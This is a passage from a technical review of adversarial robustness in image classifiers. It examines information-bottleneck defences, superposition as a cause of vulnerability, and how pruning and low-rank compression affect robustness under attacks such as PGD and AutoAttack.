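Korshunova and colleagues then combined two versions of PGD from AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, an attack that targets the wrong classes in turn, using five or ten restarts and 100 or 200 steps. The accuracy of every undefended network fell to 0%. The best CEB network kept 15.8% accuracy under attack, with clean accuracy above 90%. Other CEB networks with the same settings but different random starting weights did worse, and the researchers could not fully explain the variation. They suspect problems in training, but they also suspect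 that unreliable gradients may still have hampered the attack.

Plots of the loss around test images for the best network showed large flat regions, where gradients provide little guidance for an attack. CEB may contribute to this flatness because it penalises the distance between an image and the centre of its class but not the distance between centres. Training can therefore move the classes far apart and make the class scores large enough to mask the gradients.

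Korshunova and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the robustness of bottleneck networks, and that a bottleneck alone is not a strong defence. They call their evidence inconclusive on whether a bottleneck offers any gain over an undefended network. That seems fair for CIFAR-10, where 15.8% is well above zero but an upper bound for a single lucky network. For VIB on MNIST, the results with restarts largely undermine the original claim.

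### One bit can be fragile

Mutual information is blind to distance, which gives a more basic reason to doubt the method. Suppose an image contains a strong pattern with the value 1 or −1 and a faint one with the value 0.01 or −0.01, and both predict the label equally well. A single noisy unit could copy either:

| Unit computes | Average values | Information about the image | Input change that reverses it |
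|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × strong pattern + noise | 3 or −3 | just under 1 bit | 2 |
| 300 × faint pattern + noise | 3 or −3 | just under 1 bit | 0.02 |

The bottleneck objective and the VIB loss each give both units the same score. Noise in the representation doesn't protect the second unit, because the network amplifies the faint pattern before adding the noise. In general, making a pattern in the image fainter doesn't change its mutual information with the representation if the network amplifies it to compensate, but it does let an attacker succeed with a smaller change to the image.

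The objective can even score a fragile feature above a strong one. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the sign of the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, while the sign of the fragile average of the weak features matches it 99.9% of the time. Either sign takes one bit to record, but the strong feature's sign shares 0.71 bits of information with the label and the weak average's shares 0.99, so the weak average scores higher at every β.

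Korshunova and colleagues trained a VIB classifier on a version of this model with 100 weak features of size η = 0.3, which gives the same percentages. It was more robust than an ordinary linear classifier when it averaged predictions over noisy samples, but not when it used the means alone. This suggests that the benefit came from noise at prediction time and that the network had not learned to ignore the weak features, though the researchers write that one might expect the bottleneck to make it focus on the strong one.

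Korshunova and colleagues also designed a problem in which the robust feature is the more predictive one. The first coordinate lies between 0 and 10 for one class and between −10 and 0 for the other, so its sign always gives the label. The second lies between −1 and 1, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. The ideal representation is one bit, the sign of the first coordinate. Yet the VIB classifier also used the second coordinate, and shifting that coordinate by 1 reduced the classifier's accuracy. They suggest the training algorithm, the approximations in the loss and the competition between its two terms as possible causes. So training may not find the robust solution even when the objective favours it.

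A penalty on sensitivity would address the problem more directly. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), a review, describes a method that adds such a penalty to the bottleneck objective, using Fisher information, which measures how quickly the distribution of the representation changes as the input changes. For the two units above, with noise of standard deviation 1, the Fisher information is the square of the amplification, which is 9 for the strong pattern and 90,000 for the faint one. The penalty is therefore much larger for the faint pattern, although the mutual information is the same for both.

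### The HSIC bottleneck

Wang and colleagues replaced mutual information with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, which is easier to compute. For a batch of n images, it compares two tables of similarities, one between the images and one between their representations:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z) \approx \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K_X H K_Z H)$$

K_X and K_Z are the tables, H subtracts their averages, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. HSIC(X,Z) is large if images that resemble each other also have similar representations. Training minimises the usual loss plus λ_x times HSIC(X,Z) minus λ_y times HSIC(Y,Z), with both HSIC terms summed over all layers. The HSIC(X,Z) term removes information about the image, while the HSIC(Y,Z) term preserves information about the label.

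Unlike mutual information, HSIC depends on distances, but this does not obviously help. Wang and colleagues used similarity functions so wide that HSIC should behave roughly like a squared covariance. A unit that copies a pattern 100 times fainter than another would then add about 10,000 times less to the penalty. On its own, the first term may therefore favour faint patterns.

They do offer a theorem that links HSIC to sensitivity. For a two-class network h and any perturbation δ with an ℓ∞ size of at most r,

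$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,|h(X+\delta) - h(X)|\,\right] \le C\, r\, d\; \mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z) + o(r)$$

where d is the number of input values, o(r) is a remainder that becomes negligible for small r, and C stands for the remaining factors. If the bound held for real images, low HSIC would guarantee that small perturbations change the output little on average.

The theorem assumes that the inputs are Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. This excludes the features at issue, which are faint, low-variance patterns that predict the label. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real inputs need not be Gaussian. The proof also appears to have a gap, because it bounds the size of the network's average slope but treats this as a bound on the average size of the slope. A function that rises and falls steeply is very sensitive to changes in its input, yet its average slope can be zero.

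Adding the HSIC terms to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave small gains under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255. MART is a version of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified images.

| Adversarial training | Network | Clean accuracy, without and with HSIC | Robust accuracy, without and with HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | ResNet-18 | 84.71% → 85.73% | 43.42% → 44.46% |
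| TRADES | ResNet-18 | 84.07% → 84.10% | 49.38% → 49.43% |
| MART | ResNet-18 | 82.15% → 82.44% | 47.97% → 48.21% |
| PGD | WideResNet | 86.63% → 87.91% | 47.25% → 47.60% |
| TRADES | WideResNet | 85.66% → 85.61% | 52.71% → 53.53% |
| MART | WideResNet | 85.94% → 85.52% | 45.48% → 46.99% |

Each figure is an average over five runs, and most gains exceed the variation between runs. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, robust accuracy rose more, from 86.62% to 91.57% with PGD training.

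Removing information probably did not produce the CIFAR-10 gains. When Wang and colleagues trained the WideResNet using TRADES with only the HSIC term that removes information, robust accuracy was 45.33%, well below the 52.71% without any HSIC terms. Clean accuracy also fell, to 80.19%. On MNIST, though, that term alone gave a robust accuracy of 90.95%, nearly the full benefit.

Without adversarial training, the gains look much larger. ResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 8.57% to 34.85%, while its clean accuracy stayed at about 95%. The table shows the results as the weight on the information penalty increased. The weight on the label term was 0.05 in every row except the first.

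| λ_x | HSIC between image and last layer | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No HSIC terms | 3.45 | 95.32% | 8.57% |
| 0.004 | 30.12 | 95.45% | 5.23% |
| 0.005 | 11.56 | 95.44% | 23.73% |
| 0.006 | 6.07 | 95.35% | 34.85% |
| 0.007 | 4.81 | 95.13% | 15.80% |
| 0.008 | 4.44 | 95.13% | 8.43% |

The ordinary network has the lowest HSIC in the table but is not the most robust, so less information does not always mean more robustness. Robustness peaks at one setting and more than halves at the next. This narrow peak could be a real optimum, or it could be the setting where PGD happens to work worst. Wang and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on these networks and report that their method outperformed other bottleneck methods in almost all cases, though they call the gain without adversarial training modest.

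The MNIST results are the clearest evidence that low information doesn't imply low sensitivity. Using only the information penalty, Wang and colleagues reduced HSIC from 45.29 to 3.22. Clean accuracy stayed above 99%, but robust accuracy stayed at 0.00%. Adding the label term raised robust accuracy to 8.33% at best, which is below the roughly 10% that a network would get by always giving the same answer.

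*IB-RAR* (2023), a later bottleneck defence, applies information penalties to selected layers that are more robust than others. It reports that this improves adversarial training and, without adversarial training, gives more robustness than ordinary training and other bottleneck methods. Gradient masking is a particular concern for the results without adversarial training, because the earlier results collapsed in that setting.

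### Sorting units by how much noise they tolerate

A bottleneck can also help analyze networks after training. In *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, Kim, Lee and Ro (2022) used one to sort the units in the last convolutional layer of adversarially trained networks into robust and non-robust groups. For each image, they added a different amount of noise to each unit, adjusted so that the network still predicted the correct label. They called a unit robust if it tolerated more noise than a threshold based on the natural variation of the features. They then set one group to zero and tested how the network classified the image using only the other. The results below are for VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10.

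| Units kept | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.73% | 44.71% |
| Robust only | 99.87% | 99.38% |
| Non-robust only | 34.82% | 20.64% |

Removing the right units makes the network almost perfectly robust, but this is weaker evidence for step 3 than it seems, because the selection leaks information about the correct label. Kim and colleagues used that label to fit the noise for each image, so the choice of units favours it. The leak also shows in clean accuracy, which rose by 20 points when units were removed. *Less is More* had a similar problem with its masks. A defender doesn't know the correct label and couldn't make this selection.

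The non-robust units classify clean images with more than three times the accuracy of guessing, so deleting them would probably lower accuracy somewhat unless the remaining units carried the same information. They also appear to be involved in attacks. When PGD fooled the network, the non-robust units alone produced the same wrong label 93.43% of the time. This figure may be inflated too, because a selection that puts evidence for the correct label in the robust group leaves evidence for the wrong label in the non-robust group.

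Kim and colleagues also generated images that strongly activate each group of units. The images for the non-robust group contained recognisable parts of objects, often from the class that the attack had made the network predict. So, at least in adversarially trained networks, units can be easy to disturb and still encode features that people recognise. Such units would count as fragile under step 2, but they would not be the ignored features described in step 1.

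In their last experiment, they attacked each group by searching for perturbations that increased the influence of its units on the loss. Accuracy fell to 27.4% when the attack targeted the non-robust units and to 35.9% when it targeted the robust ones. Both are below the 42.0% under AutoAttack, but the comparison may be unfair because the new attack penalises the ℓ2 length of a perturbation and its formula sets no ℓ∞ limit. Targeting the non-robust units reduced accuracy more, as expected, but the difference is fairly small, so a network that kept only the units most tolerant of noise would still be quite vulnerable to attack.

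## Packing many features into few dimensions

A network with a small layer can keep all its features in superposition, as overlapping directions. An attacker can then alter one feature by changing others that overlap with it. Narrowing a layer to remove fragile features could therefore make the remaining ones more fragile.

### How overlapping features interfere

Suppose that feature i has activation aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, so that the representation h is the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. A network can read feature j by projecting h onto vⱼ, which gives

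$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum is interference from the other features, each weighted by the inner product of its direction with vⱼ. Features whose directions are at right angles don't interfere with each other, because the inner product is zero.

Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart and each representing a feature, have inner products of −1/2. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, which recovers the features exactly. If features 1 and 2 both have a value of 1, the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come out at half strength. Superposition therefore works well when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. But an attacker can change many features at once. Raising features 2 and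 3 by 0.1 each lowers the readout of feature 1 by 0.1, although feature 1 itself hasn't changed.

The attacker's advantage depends on the norm. An attacker who can change the three features by an ℓ2 length of ε can shift the readout of feature 1 by 1.22ε, and one who can change each feature by ε can shift it by 2ε. If every feature had its own dimension, both could shift it only by ε. When n directions of length 1 are spread evenly over m dimensions, the squared inner products of any one direction with all n of them add up to n/m. Packing 100 features into 20 dimensions therefore lets an ℓ2 attacker shift a readout √5, or about 2.2, times as far, and an ℓ∞ attacker up to about 21 times as far. These figures assume that the attacker can set each feature directly. In an image network the attacker changes pixels, and the earlier layers limit which combinations of feature changes those pixels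 can produce.

### Vulnerability in toy models

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data whose features they had defined. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list of features x to a shorter vector h = Wx, rebuilds it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), and learns to minimize the squared error. When the features were dense, the network kept only as many as h had dimensions, placed them at right angles and dropped the less important ones. When the features were sparse, it represented more features than h had dimensions. For example, it arranged five equally important features in two dimensions as a regular pentagon.

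To measure the packing, Elhage and colleagues summed the squared entries of W and divided by the number of dimensions. This gives roughly the number of features per dimension, because a feature's column in W has a length of about 1 if the network represents the feature and about 0 if it doesn't. They then attacked the networks with an ℓ2 budget of a tenth of the average input length. Gradient descent was a poor attack on very sparse data because the ReLU units output zero 99% of the time, which masks the gradient. The researchers instead calculated the best attack on each feature and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

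More data would not fix this, because even a network that fits unlimited sparse data as well as possible uses superposition. But Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice. Adversarial training reduced superposition in their toy models, but eliminating it required training against attacks 80% as long as the input vector.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis trained 30 networks to compress 100 equally important features into 20 units, with between 10% and 100% of the features active in each input. Their main attack added a little random noise to avoid gradient masking, then took a single gradient step. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 under the attack used by Elhage and colleagues.

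The sparser networks also faced sparser test inputs, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have made them look more robust, because fewer ReLU units are active to pass on a perturbation. They also compared networks on the same data with and without adversarial training on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. The adversarially trained networks had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. In one comparison, the average interference between features was twice as high in the ordinary network. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their packing alone, so adversarial training probably helped in other ways too.

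Vulnerability also dipped sharply at one point as packing increased, when the features settled into antipodal pairs, in which two features share a dimension and point in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. One likely reason for the dip is that interference within such a pair is always negative. It can weaken an active feature but can't switch on an inactive one, because the ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs.

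### Indirect evidence from ResNet-18

The true features of a real network are unknown, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions and reconstruct each activation vector from only a few of them. They expected reconstruction error to be higher for networks with more superposition, which have more features to fit and more interference between them. They trained sparse autoencoders on four ResNet-18 networks, one ordinary and three adversarially trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of dictionary entries per vector, the error was consistently lower for the more robust networks.

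Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of another change that would lower the autoencoder's error, but a lower effective dimension might. Activations that vary in only a few directions are easy to rebuild from a few dictionary entries, but if the network still represents many features in those directions, the features overlap more. The error can't show whether a network dropped features or squeezed them together, which is the distinction that matters for compression.

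In the last stage of ResNet-18, PGD raised the average number of active dictionary entries from 126 to 351, which would make sense if attacks work by switching on many interfering features at once. A one-step attack raised it only to 128, so an unusual input isn't enough to produce the effect. But the autoencoders were trained on clean images, and they may simply need more entries to describe activations far from their training data.

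Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot vary superposition in a real network and measure the effect on robustness. Their ResNet-18 results instead concern how robustness affects superposition. They consider superposition a major factor in adversarial vulnerability, but the evidence that it causes vulnerability comes from the toy models.

### A task without spurious features

Stevinson and colleagues built a classification task in which compression is the only source of fragility. The input has a block of numbers for each of k classes. Each number is either zero or a random value between 0 and 1, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest total. Every number is real evidence for its class, so the data contain no spurious features. A linear layer W_e compresses the input to m dimensions, and a second linear layer scores each class c by projecting the compressed input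 onto a direction w_c. The networks reached more than 95% accuracy. The rule for the correct class is known, so the researchers could recompute that class after every attack and count only attacks that changed the network's answer but not the correct class.

An example with four classes shows how such an attack works. The network represents the evidence for each class as one number along a direction in a plane, and the directions for classes 1 to 4 point right, up, left and down. Opposite classes interfere, so the score for class 1 is the evidence for class 1 minus that for class 3, and the score for class 2 is the evidence for class 2 minus that for class 4.

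| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before the attack | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Score before the attack | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.80 | −0.70 |
| Evidence after the attack | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Score after the attack | 0.74 | 0.76 | −0.74 | −0.76 |

Class 1 still has the most evidence, but the network now predicts class 2. Half of the shift in the gap between their scores comes from the changes to classes 3 and 4, which are irrelevant to whether the input belongs to class 1 or class 2.

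To move the network from a source class s to a target class t, the attacker has to raise the gap between their scores. A perturbation δ changes that gap by (w_t − w_s)·W_eδ. For a fixed ℓ2 length, the change is largest when δ points along

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}\,(w_t - w_s)$$

In the example, this formula changes all four inputs by the same amount, with the signs shown in the table. Stevinson and colleagues compared the formula's perturbations with those that PGD found, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random directions scored about zero.

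They take this as evidence that PGD exploits interference, but the match does little to show whether interference causes the vulnerability. The formula is the gradient of the gap between two scores, and PGD follows gradients. In a linear network, the formula and PGD should agree closely at any width, even if no features overlap.

The effect of width is stronger evidence. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned to place the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget tested. Stevinson and colleagues also measured robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 while they varied the number of classes:

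| Width of the layer | One class per dimension | Two per dimension | Three per dimension | Four per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

With one class per dimension, no attack succeeded without superposition, but robust accuracy is still below 100%, probably because ordinary mistakes and attacks that change the correct class also count as failures. Each row mixes the effects of superposition and task difficulty, since more classes also make the task harder. Comparing results with similar numbers of classes but different numbers of dimensions separates the two effects. Robust accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions. The narrower layer was far more fragile even though its task was slightly easier, and nothing spurious in the data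 could explain the difference. This contradicts the idea that shrinking a representation is safe in itself.

Overlap isn't always harmful. When three classes are 120 degrees apart, each score equals one and a half times the class's own evidence minus half the total evidence. The amount subtracted is the same for every class, so the class with the most evidence always has the highest score. The same arrangement works for k classes in k − 1 dimensions, which agrees with the earlier point that nine directions are enough to compare ten classes. With fewer dimensions, the interference can no longer be equal for every pair of classes, and an attacker can use the difference.

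The rank of a layer doesn't determine which attacks work. Stevinson and colleagues give an example of two layers that each represent three classes in a plane, with classes 1 and 2 along the two axes. If class 3 points halfway between them, an attack that turns class 1 into class 2 doesn't change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 points along (1, −1) instead, the same attack changes the evidence for class 3 more than the evidence for class 1 or class 2. Explanations of low-rank fragility based only on how far the weights stretch an input miss this difference.

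### Why attacks transfer between toy networks

If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, the inner products between directions are the same in both networks, and so is the best attack. Stevinson and colleagues therefore expected attacks to transfer between networks that arrange their classes in similar ways. They varied how the classes occur together in the training data and trained networks from different random starting weights.

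When the classes were independent, the arrangements differed from network to network, and only 5% of attacks made on one network fooled another. When the classes were active in pairs, 33% of attacks transferred. When the classes formed a circle in which neighbours tended to be active together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

Ilyas and colleagues attributed the transfer of attacks between networks to useful but fragile patterns that different networks learn from the same images. In the toy task, attacks transfer without any such patterns, so transfer alone is not enough to show that networks share them. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could also explain the results of the relabelled-image experiment, if the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features.

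### Image classifiers with a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. They inserted a linear layer of two, three, five or ten units before the ten class scores and trained the whole network on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples. Clean accuracy was 89.3% with ten units and 58.7% with two.

The class directions alone predict that, in an attack from class s to class t, the score of any other class c should change in proportion to w_c·(w_t − w_s). For each successful attack, the researchers compared this prediction for the eight other classes with how strongly the perturbation pushed each score, according to the gradients with respect to the pixels. At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, the correlation between the two was 0.89 with two units, 0.81 with three, 0.59 with five and 0.16 with ten. For instance, one attack that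 turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as the class directions predicted.

Much of this pattern is unavoidable. In a layer of two units, an attack can only move the representation within a plane, and any move from the source class towards the target also fixes the changes in the other eight scores. With ten units, the average overlap between class directions was 0.12, close to the 1/9 expected for ten evenly spread directions. When directions are evenly spread, a move from one class to another doesn't change the other scores, so there is little to predict. The correlation therefore describes the structure of successful attacks but doesn't measure how many attacks succeed.

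Stevinson and colleagues report robust accuracy in an appendix for a set of networks with slightly different clean accuracy. The last column of the table gives accuracy on images with common corruptions such as blur, noise and weather effects.

| Units in the bottleneck | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
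| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

Narrowing the layer from ten units to two lowered robust accuracy by only 2.3 points, while clean accuracy fell by more than 31. Of the images that each network classified correctly without an attack, 20% were still classified correctly under attack with two units, and about 15% with ten. So severe crowding in the narrowest layer did not make these classifiers clearly easier to fool, although it had done so in the toy task. Narrowing the layer also did not bring the useful gain in robustness that Shah and colleagues would have predicted.

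Stevinson and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same figures. They argue that if vulnerability were only a side effect of low capacity, robust accuracy should have fallen along with accuracy on corrupted images, so a more specific mechanism must be responsible. The flat robust accuracy is evidence against low capacity as the explanation, but it is equally strong evidence against crowding in the last layer as the main source of vulnerability. The earlier layers were probably already so fragile that the width of the last one made little difference. A perturbation budget below 2/255 might have shown a clearer effect, because all four networks had robust accuracy close to zero.

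The large loss of clean accuracy seems specific to the vision transformer. A ResNet-50 reached 94.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with two units and 97.2% with ten. On CIFAR-100, it reached 83.1% with 20 units and 83.2% with 100. This supports step 4, since a very narrow layer can be enough for accuracy. Class directions also overlapped more in the narrow ResNet-50 layers, and the correlation with attack structure rose, but Stevinson and colleagues do not report robust accuracy for those layers.

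Stronger weight decay can also pack features into fewer dimensions in a network that has no narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with 384-unit representations on CIFAR-10 and counted how many principal components captured 95% of the variance. As they increased the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0, this number fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between interference and attack structure rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that standard regularisation may create vulnerabilities by accident. The experiment measured only attack structure, so it doesn't show whether the networks with more weight decay were easier to fool.

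In a preliminary test of a different kind of compactness, Stevinson and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to rebuild the activations of one layer in a larger vision transformer from a dictionary of 49,152 features. If attacks depended on details outside those features, rebuilding the layer should have removed those details. On attacked images that had always fooled the network, accuracy rose to only 1% or 2% when the rebuilt layer was an early or middle one. At the last layer they tested, it rose to 11%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 100% to 86%. The attacks weren't designed to get past the autoencoder, so an adaptive attack would probably succeed more often.

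Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but say they haven't shown it to be necessary. An attacker uses whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input. Superposition may provide that weakness in networks with little capacity and matter much less in others. Their image results cover only the class directions in the last layer, because finding the features in earlier layers is much harder.

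### When a small layer drops features

A small layer would avoid this problem if training made it drop features instead of overlapping them. Elhage and colleagues studied the choice in its simplest form, with two features and one dimension. The network can keep one feature and always output the average value of the other, or it can store them as an antipodal pair. Suppose that the features are equally important and that each is active with probability p. The expected squared errors are

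$$\text{drop one: } \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4} \qquad\qquad \text{overlap both: } \frac{p^2}{3}$$

Overlapping two features causes error only when both are active, which happens with probability p². Overlapping is better than dropping one feature whenever p is below 4/7, but at p = 0.9 dropping one is better. At p = 0.1, dropping a feature gives about nine times the error of overlapping the two, and overlapping remains better even if the second feature is only 6% as important as the first.

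A narrow layer trained in the ordinary way thus tends to drop common or unimportant features and to overlap rare and useful ones. Neither formula accounts for how easily an attacker can reverse a feature. Step 3 would hold in this model only if the fragile features were the common or unimportant ones. The relabelling experiment suggests that many fragile patterns in images are quite useful for predicting the label, so keeping them helps a network trained in the ordinary way.

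Features that usually occur together pose another problem. Elhage and colleagues found that a network with room for only one of two such features keeps their sum and discards their difference. If one feature is robust and the other fragile, the result is a single direction that mixes both, like the contaminated units that Goh described. An attacker can then reverse the fragile feature to corrupt the readout, and no later layer can separate the two because their difference has been lost.

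Adversarial training changes which features the network drops. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Adam Elimadi compressed 100 features into 20 units. Thirty of the features were strong, with their values multiplied by 6, and the other 70 were weak, with theirs multiplied by 0.2. On the two sparsest datasets, ordinary training kept all 100 features in superposition, but adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak ones, as it did at every other sparsity level tested.

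The compression argument depends on this behaviour, but the setup made it easy to produce. The attack budget was roughly 1, a tenth of the average input length, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2. An attacker could therefore wipe out several weak features at once, and ignoring them added very little to the reconstruction error. The weak features also weren't used to predict a label. A classifier that dropped useful but fragile features would lose some clean accuracy, as happens in the model of Tsipras and colleagues.

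*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the activity of a sparse autoencoder to estimate how many features a layer effectively uses. It reports that adversarial training can increase this number when the task is simple and the network has plenty of capacity, but reduces it when capacity is scarce relative to the task. A deliberately narrow layer is closer to the second case, so adversarial training is more likely to make it drop features than pack them more tightly. The attacks used in training, rather than the layer's narrowness, would then determine which features are dropped.

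## Pruned and low-rank networks

Engineers usually remove weights from a network to save memory and computing time. The representation may or may not get smaller, but it changes, because the remaining weights determine how strongly each direction of the input affects the activations. A network can therefore lose nine tenths of its weights and keep its clean accuracy, but respond to an attack differently than before.

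### Weights, neurons and rank

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in the network, often the smallest ones. A unit remains as long as some of its weights do, so layers usually keep their width. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, or whole filters in a convolutional network. Removing a filter also removes its activation map, so structured pruning narrows the representation.

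Low-rank factorisation replaces an n-by-n weight matrix with a product of smaller ones, W = USVᵀ, where U and V are n by r and S is r by r. For n = 512 and r = 32, the three factors have 33,792 entries instead of 262,144, a reduction of 87%. The layer still computes 512 weighted sums, which lie in a 32-dimensional subspace, but Sanyal and colleagues found that the ReLU that follows can raise the rank again. Reducing the number of parameters therefore does not necessarily reduce the dimension of the representation.

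### Smooth fitting takes many parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, gave a general reason to worry about removing weights. Suppose that a function f with p parameters fits n noisy training examples, each with d input values, more closely than the noise should allow. Apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the noise and the fit, its Lipschitz constant then satisfies

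$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

About n parameters are enough to fit the examples at all, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd.

The proof uses a counting argument. When the input dimension d is high, a smooth function gives almost the same output for nearly every random input, so the chance that one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L matches the noise in n labels is around exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to match the noise only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law that L must be at least about √(nd/p).

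The law assumes that the inputs come from a distribution with the property just described, called isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Gaussian distributions have this property. The law also assumes that the labels contain real noise, that the parameters are of moderate size, and that small changes to the parameters change the function only slightly. The last two assumptions rule out tricks such as storing a whole dataset in the digits of one number.

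For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 images × 3,072 input dimensions, or about 154 million, while a ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. Removing 90% of them would raise the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant by a factor of √10, or 3.2. But real images vary in far fewer than 3,072 directions. If the effective number were 100, nd would be 5 million and the unpruned network would already be large enough. The law does not apply to a pruned network that no longer memorises noisy labels. It also concerns the network's steepest slope anywhere, which may be far from any image. Like the digit experiments of Mądry and colleagues, the law is therefore a reason to be careful with heavy pruning, but it is not evidence against a large network with a narrow last layer.

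### The early case for moderate sparsity

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reported in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* that pruning makes networks more robust up to a point. For linear classifiers, they found that sparse weights help against ℓ∞ attacks but not against ℓ2 attacks, which agrees with the earlier comparison of the two norms. For deep networks, they expected sparsity to help against both. They proved that setting more weights to zero at random lowers, on average, an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

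A lower Lipschitz constant does not by itself make a network more robust. Halving every weight in a ReLU network without bias terms lowers the constant, but it also shrinks the gaps between class scores by the same factor, so every prediction stays the same. Setting weights to zero may partly have the same effect.

Guo and colleagues repeatedly removed the smallest third of the remaining weights and retrained the network. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, robustness to both kinds of attack rose and then fell as sparsity increased. They also penalised activations directly, which tests sparse activation as a form of compactness. The results below are for a small MNIST network with two hidden layers. The last column is the average ℓ2 change that DeepFool needed, with misclassified images counted as zero.

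| Inactive units before the last layer | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a one-step ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 98.20% | 28.62% | 1.32 |
| 76% | 98.27% | 39.93% | 1.59 |
| 95% | 97.96% | 20.98% | 1.14 |

As compression increased, accuracy under attack rose by 11 points and then fell by 19, while clean accuracy barely changed. Measuring clean accuracy alone would therefore not have revealed that compression had gone too far. Heavy pruning also reduced robustness in earlier work. Fooling a convolutional network that had lost 99% of its weights took an average input change of 1.74, compared with 2.72 for the original.

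The tests used one-step attacks, DeepFool, and Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack, but not PGD. DeepFool failed on some images for the CIFAR-10 ResNets, which probably indicates gradient masking, since DeepFool doesn't limit the size of the perturbation. The fall in robustness at high sparsity is more reliable than the rise before it, because the successful attacks found real adversarial examples, while gradient masking may explain some of the failed ones.

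### Pruning under AutoAttack

Later methods combined pruning with adversarial training. In *Adversarial Pruning*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) found 26 such methods, only nine of which had been tested with AutoAttack. They obtained working code for 11 of the 26, pruned 168 networks, and attacked them all with AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

The table shows the clean and robust accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 when three of the methods remove individual weights. HARP learns which weights matter under attack and how much to prune each layer. HYDRA also learns which weights matter but prunes the same fraction of every layer. PwoA trains the pruned network to imitate a robust one.

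| Method | Before pruning | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 81.30% / 49.48% | 83.38% / 45.40% | 83.38% / 45.69% | 83.11% / 45.50% |
| HYDRA | 79.28% / 46.92% | 76.74% / 43.34% | 76.16% / 42.45% | 72.21% / 38.80% |
| PwoA | 81.30% / 49.48% | 83.29% / 45.35% | 82.58% / 41.25% | 76.33% / 28.95% |

HARP removed 99% of the weights and lost only four points of robust accuracy, so most of the weights in a robust network are dispensable. Still, robust accuracy fell while clean accuracy rose slightly, the opposite of what one would expect if pruning discarded fragile features first.

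Removing whole filters tests a smaller representation more directly than removing single weights, and it usually did more harm. With 90% of the parameters removed, HARP's robust accuracy was 41.59% when it removed filters and 45.40% when it removed single weights. TwinRep, a method that prunes during training, was the exception on CIFAR-10. Its ResNet-18 had 45.58% robust accuracy after filter pruning removed half its parameters and 44.30% after it removed 90%. The benchmark has no unpruned TwinRep network for comparison.

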